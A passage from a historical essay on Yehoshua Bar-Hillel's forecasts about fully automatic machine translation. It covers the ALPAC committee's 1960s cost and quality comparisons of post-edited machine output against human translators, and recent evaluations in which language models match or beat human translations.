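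Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from Bull and two colleagues. The last 20 percent of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent would remain impossible. He estimated that no existing method could leave fewer than five or six ambiguous words in such a sentence without seriously endangering the quality, but he gave no count to support this. In his first survey he had used the same arithmetic for the opposite purpose, to argue that the huge number of combinations made the post-editor's job look harder than it was. Here he argued that the fall in that number made the machine's progress look greater than it was.

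Some groups were willing to accept a smooth translation that was right about "95%" of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this was the wrong compromise, because smooth English would hide the plausible mistranslations he feared. He preferred output that was rough or offered several choices, so the editor could see what the machine had left unresolved.

### From "practically excluded" to "never"

Bar-Hillel's forecast had changed by then. In his June 1952 address, he called full automation "practically excluded", but not impossible in principle. He thought a machine with an elaborate enough dictionary of phrases could find the one translation of any unambiguous sentence, and that something close to this might even be practicable in a sufficiently narrow field. The obstacle he saw in 1952 was the size of the dictionary. In the 1951 survey, he had similarly blamed the lack of word-sequence frequencies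 and of machines that could learn.

By 1960 he claimed to have an almost complete demonstration that FAHQT was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". But in the appendix containing the demonstration, he twice says only that FAHQT was out of the question for the foreseeable future. In 1962 he dropped that qualification and wrote that, even for scientific texts, the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". His example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", where a physicist usually knows whether the protons are slow too.

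His reason had also changed. He no longer thought that better statistics would help much, and he regarded the enthusiasm for them as left over from the early 1950s, when many people expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most such problems. He now argued that the machine lacked knowledge of the world. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, considers this the ultimate reason for Bar-Hillel's pessimism. This reason supports a stronger conclusion than the old one because linguists can always count more words, but nobody knew how to write down what every reader knows.

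But Bar-Hillel left open the possibility that a learning machine might succeed. In the 1960 survey he also wrote that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations, and he expected that Yngve's group would have to study machines that could learn. In 1962 he dismissed speculation about using such machines for translation as premature at best, but that is not an argument that they would fail. His "never" was therefore well supported only for machines that follow rules and dictionaries written by people.

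### What the 1950s produced

Bar-Hillel's negative forecast was right for the decade after the survey. No group is known to have produced unedited translations of general scientific text as good as a qualified translator's. Bar-Hillel visited almost all the major American centres in late 1958 and found that an expert could often make good sense of the raw output, but he thought one could call it translation "only with difficulty". He was not a neutral judge, since he had predicted this result, but Hutchins also describes the results of the decade after the Georgetown demonstration as disappointing. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee set up by the American funders, noted that the output of the later Georgetown systems needed editing.

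Machine translations took longer to read without a human editor. According to one report that Bar-Hillel cited in 1962, reading a machine translation took about four times as long as reading a human one. In an example of his own, he assumed it took only twice as long. If a hundred scientists each spend six minutes on a page translated by a person, they spend ten hours in all. If the machine's version takes them twelve minutes each, they spend twenty hours, so using the machine saves the translator two hours but adds ten hours of reading.

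### The forecast today

The later claim, that a machine would never approach a qualified translator, has proved false. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual comparison of translation systems, with language pairs such as English to Chinese, English to Icelandic and Japanese to Chinese. Professional annotators marked the errors in translations of whole documents, many of which the organisers had chosen for their difficulty. The human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so in the other nine at least one machine did better. The best system overall was Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also reports that machines now surpass the human reference translation in accuracy, which Bar-Hillel thought they could not achieve unaided.

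Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. They did not test scientific papers, the texts Bar-Hillel mostly had in mind. A human editor may still improve a machine's translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking in which post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every machine, and translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, though no human judges had confirmed that ranking.

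The earlier and more modest forecast, that accurate pure MT was out of reach for the foreseeable future, holds up much better. It was right for decades, and Bar-Hillel also identified the two things that were missing, word-sequence statistics and the ability to learn. Language models combine them by learning from enormous amounts of text which words are likely to follow which, though without the complete table of frequencies he had imagined. The models also pick up much of their knowledge of things like boxes and playpens from the same text, so nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia. As late as 1996 Nirenburg expected the open-endedness of language to defeat statistical methods, but he also pointed out that the best chess programs were already competitive with grandmasters despite having little knowledge of strategy.

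## Could a machine and an editor compete with a translator?

Bar-Hillel also predicted in his survey that a machine working with a post-editor might well match a human translator in speed and accuracy. Some of his colleagues agreed that the machine would need help but wanted to provide it differently.

### Other ways to divide the work

Reifler preferred a pre-editor, who would mark the intended meaning of words such as *Hahn*. The advantage is that the person who decides what a word means is reading the original. To make this easier, according to Hutchins, Reifler envisaged a device into which the pre-editor would dial the text. Whenever a word had several possible translations, its dictionary entry would appear on a screen to choose from. Reifler hoped that authors might mark their own texts. He also proposed new spelling rules for all languages, with a capital second letter for main verbs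 and a capital third letter for adjectives, so that a German would write *er hEgt die frOmme Hoffnung* ("he cherishes the pious hope").

Bar-Hillel objected that nobody could foresee all the problems of translating into another language. A German who knows no English, for example, has no reason to mark whether an *Uhr* is a clock or a watch. Reifler's screen would have dealt with many such cases by prompting the pre-editor, but Reifler thought pre-editing put too great a burden on the person preparing the text and had turned to post-editing by 1953, according to Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel was slightly more favorable to pre-editing in his 1960 survey. He regretted that almost everyone was ignoring pre-editors, since a typist could easily mark which full stops end a sentence, a distinction that is hard to program.

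Richens and Booth thought a post-editor could manage with much less help from the machine. Their mechanical dictionary did little grammatical work beyond analysing endings, and they illustrated it with specimens from some twenty languages. James Perry of MIT found that a word-by-word translation from Russian could omit some of the grammatical information without becoming much harder to understand. Bar-Hillel replied that Richens and Booth had not shown that a machine could generally do without syntax. Oswald expected word-by-word output to be mostly unintelligible, which Bar-Hillel thought too pessimistic. By 1960 Bar-Hillel accepted that an expert editor could turn word-by-word output from Russian into a translation of professional quality, with "some very restricted use of the original text".

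Oswald himself proposed specialist glossaries that usually gave one translation for a word and never more than two. He found that even the non-technical nouns in German papers on brain surgery came from a predictable range. In 1953 he and Richard Lawson concluded that a glossary of under 5,000 entries, with an analysis of endings and a little syntax, was enough for such papers, and that the major linguistic problems of practical MT were solved. Bar-Hillel thought their evidence did not fully support such a large claim. He also expected that even a specialist vocabulary would need entries for idioms. Hutchins adds that few texts keep to one field and that a machine can't easily tell when they leave it.

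### Storage and grammar

Engineers made good progress on the large, fast store that the survey had called for. Telemeter-Magnetics, a California company, developed the photoscopic disc for the US Air Force, and Reifler's group in Seattle prepared a dictionary of about 200,000 Russian entries to go on it. Bar-Hillel believed the entries were inflected forms, the separate shapes a word takes in a text. Russian has about a million of these, so the dictionary would have held roughly a fifth of them. He complained that the Air Force's name for the disc, the "Automatic Language Translator Mark I", was misleading because the disc only stored the dictionary.

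Work on grammar went much more slowly. Bar-Hillel had allowed "a year or two" for a provisional operational syntax, but his 1960 survey describes no complete syntax for any language. Garvin's team at Georgetown had spent two years working only on a program for Russian syntax. The program handled a large class of sentences, but the team had not yet established its limits or removed all its errors. Harris's group in Philadelphia had made "amazingly great progress" with English, but on a computer whose fast memory was too small for translation.

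Bar-Hillel's own method, which tried every combination of the words' grammatical categories, also had problems. The more sentences he considered, the more categories the words needed. "Paul thought that John slept soundly" has 36 combinations even with fairly short lists of categories, and he now feared that a thirty-word sentence might need trillions of operations. At the speed he had assumed in 1952, one trillion operations would take nearly six months. The method also fails on "He looked it up" because it groups only neighbouring words, and *it* comes between *looked* and *up*.

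This mattered for the forecast because Bar-Hillel had assumed that the machine would sort out the grammar before the post-editor saw the text.

### The cost of a word

The first useful cost figures came from Anthony Oettinger's group at Harvard, which had a working Russian-English dictionary program by 1959. According to Bar-Hillel, it translated word by word at about 17 words a minute on a UNIVAC I computer and 25 on a UNIVAC II. This was 4 to 6 times as fast as an expert translator, but time on the UNIVAC II cost 100 times as much as the translator's. Even before editing, each word therefore cost about 17 to 25 times as much as one translated by a person (100 ÷ 6 to 100 ÷ 4).

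Vincent Giuliano, a member of the group, estimated that a newer computer with the photoscopic disc could work 20 to 40 times as fast. The raw output would then cost slightly more than a good human translation. Editing it would probably cost almost as much as translating from scratch, so the total would still be about twice the cost of a human translation. Scientists with excellent Russian would find the output a hindrance.

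Someone also had to type the Russian text into the machine. Bar-Hillel thought this might cost half a cent a word, when a complete human translation cost one to three cents a word. He hoped for a machine that could read print, which might cut the cost of this step to a twentieth of a cent.

He nevertheless renewed his forecast, writing that within three to five years it should be possible to set up translation centres that could compete on cost after a short period of subsidy. He expected the editing alone to cost at least half as much as a human translation for the near future. But he described a similar belief, about when machine and editor together would start to pay, as "somewhat irrational", because nobody had properly evaluated many of the factors.

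### The first working services

The first services did appear within about five years. ALPAC, the funders' committee, assessed them in *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966). In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown researchers tried to produce useful translations and had to resort to post-editing. The edited translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human translations and cost more, though the committee did not say how much.

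The Air Force ran a larger service at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which became fully operational in February 1964. Its machine, the IBM Mark II, translated about 100,000 Russian words a day for post-editors to correct. The consultants Arthur D. Little estimated the cost per 1,000 Russian words. The split in the first row of this table follows from their finding that assembling the pages, with their figures and equations, took 40 percent of the machine's total:

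| Method | Translating, editing and checking | Assembling the pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and post-editor | about $22 | about $14 | $36 |
| Air Force translators | $26 | $14 | $40 |
| Contract translators | $28 | $5 | $33 |

The committee compared the totals and concluded that the machine was somewhat cheaper than the Air Force's own translators but more expensive than contractors. The contractors were cheaper only because their pages cost less to assemble, and for translating and editing alone, the machine was the cheapest of the three. This advantage may not have been real, because the machine's figure leaves out overheads and the cost of the equipment, while the contractors' price includes their overheads.

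Bar-Hillel's estimate for editing was about right. Post-editing made up 31 percent of the cost of machine translation, or about $11, roughly half the $23 the Air Force spent to have its own staff translate the same number of words. Typing in the text cost $4.10, or 0.4 cents a word, which was also close to his figure. This was only 11 percent of the total, so a print-reading machine would have made little difference.

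Using a machine with an editor also saved some skilled work. The National Academy of Sciences committee calculated that an agency translating 50,000 words a day would need either 25 translators or, with a machine, a staff of 22, including 14 post-editors. If the Air Force's translations were satisfactory, it had arguably passed the test that Bar-Hillel set in 1954 for convincing a sceptic. The committee, however, thought that an agency "might as well hire a few more translators".

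The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency whose translators worked part-time at home, was much cheaper, charging $16 per 1,000 English words. The committee said that the agency could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, but this compared a price per English word with a price per Russian word. A Russian text becomes about a third longer in English, so the agency's charge was equivalent to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60 percent of the machine's cost. The agency's price also included overheads. It had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. The shortage of bilingual experts, which had been Bar-Hillel's main reason for wanting a machine, no longer existed for translation into English.

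Machine translation also took longer overall. The machine translated about 7,500 words an hour, but the average document took 109 days to come back because it waited in queues for editing and production. Contractors needed about 75 days for a document of average length, and the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

The evidence on quality also favours the human translators, though less clearly than the committee suggested. In a 1965 test, people read post-edited translations 11 percent more slowly than human ones, and their comprehension was 13 percent lower in physics and 23 percent lower in the earth sciences. The committee also had seven editors rank five translations from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Air Force, and the editors generally preferred the Service's. But the Air Force translation they liked least was an unedited human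 draft, the documents were all different, and the committee itself calculated that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

### What the editors thought

For another experiment in the National Academy of Sciences report, 23 people translated one passage from a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. But the four fastest translators were more than a third slower at post-editing, while the four slowest were 59 percent faster as a group. (The committee gives this increase as 37 percent, apparently because it divided by the higher speed.) The ten who had post-edited before were no faster than the others. However, the participants timed themselves, and six offered to post-edit regularly for half their usual pay rate or less. The committee wondered whether they had exaggerated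 how long post-editing took.

Most of the editors found the work tedious. They complained about contorted syntax and too many alternative translations, although Bar-Hillel had recommended giving editors a choice. Some said the output helped with technical terms. The physicist Robert Beyer, who tried post-editing separately, spent at least as long on it as he would have spent translating.

Arthur D. Little counted 7,573 corrections that editors had made to Air Force machine translations. Over a third supplied words that the machine had left out, and more than half of those words were articles. A quarter replaced wrong words, and 13 percent changed the word order. Only 4.5 percent dealt with words left in Russian, so large dictionaries had filled most of the gaps that worried Bar-Hillel in the survey. Editors still did most of the grammatical work that he had wanted the machine to do.

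The committee found machine aids for translators more promising than post-editing. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they wanted help with in an English text, and a computer printed a list of German equivalents. In a tiny trial with four translators, those without a list took 66 percent longer on average, and those with one made a third fewer errors. The method is close to Oswald's specialist glossary, except that a person does the translating. The committee estimated that such a system could translate 11 million Russian words for $310,000, compared with $400,000 for post-editing.

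ALPAC's critics thought it had treated MT unfairly. Zbigniew Pankowicz, of the Air Force laboratory that had sponsored the Mark II, accused the committee of using obsolete figures and distorting its estimates in favour of human translators. The mistake over English and Russian words gives him some support. But leaving out the machine's overheads made it look less expensive, and two of the committee's members, Oettinger and David Hays of RAND, had led MT groups themselves. The committee mainly considered the needs of the American government, which wanted translation from Russian into English and had plenty of cheap translators available. This is a more serious limitation, because it makes the cost comparison of little use for other languages or countries.

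### Could the editor do without the original?

Bar-Hillel wanted a post-editor who knew the subject but not the source language, whereas the Air Force's post-editors had to be proficient in Russian. In the experiment with 23 participants, only one seldom needed to look at the original, and eight said they almost had to translate it. But all of them knew Russian and had the original in front of them, so they had no reason to try to do without it. The committee did not test any editors who knew no Russian.

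The nearest substitute is an experiment that the psychologist John Carroll ran for the committee. He asked 18 Harvard students who had studied science but knew no Russian to rate sentences for clarity on a nine-point scale. Three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could understand the general idea only after considerable study. The students then read a careful translation of each sentence and rated how much it added to what they had understood. The two ratings agreed closely, with only a few sentences much clearer than they were accurate, or the reverse. An editor who knew no Russian could therefore usually have told from a sentence's lack of clarity that it might be wrong.

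In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), Bar-Hillel doubted that a post-editor could correct the plausible mistranslations that had long worried him, but he did not conclude that the editor had to be able to read the original. In 1960 he still hoped to do without bilingual post-editors, but only "after some additional time".

Hutchins considers the assumption mistaken, because a post-editor who wants good quality has to be able to check what the author meant. He excuses Bar-Hillel because no system had yet produced any output. Hutchins also says that translations that read sensibly but have the wrong meaning have proved less dangerous in practice than Bar-Hillel feared. That may be because practising editors check the original.

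Modern systems make far fewer mistakes, so an editor has less to correct, but their fluency makes the remaining mistakes harder to notice. Kocmi and colleagues found in 2025 that systems still had trouble with specialised terms. A chemist editing a translation may notice a wrong term if it makes the chemistry absurd, but if the sentence is plausible, the chemist needs the original to find the mistake.

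### The six tasks in 1960

Bar-Hillel ended the survey with six tasks, the last of which was to construct universal grammars. By 1960 he had lost faith in a related idea, pursued by groups in Cambridge and the Soviet Union, of translating every language into a common intermediate language and from that into the target language. Its supporters pointed out that translating directly between ten languages takes 10 × 9 = 90 programs, while using an intermediate language takes only 20. Bar-Hillel replied that using one of the ten languages as the intermediate takes only 18, so the saving is no reason to invent a new language.

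His 1960 survey gives this picture of the six tasks:

| Task | Progress by 1960 |
|---|---|
| Index of word forms | About 200,000 Russian entries in Seattle, roughly a fifth of the total |
| Large, fast store | Photoscopic disc developed, but the Harvard and Philadelphia groups still short of memory |
| Bilingual dictionary of stems | Working Russian-English dictionary at Harvard; no agreement on whether to store stems or full forms |
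| Operational syntax | Partial programs for several languages, none complete |
| Experiments comparing partnerships | Hardly begun |
| Universal grammars | Several proposals for intermediate languages, with no practical results |
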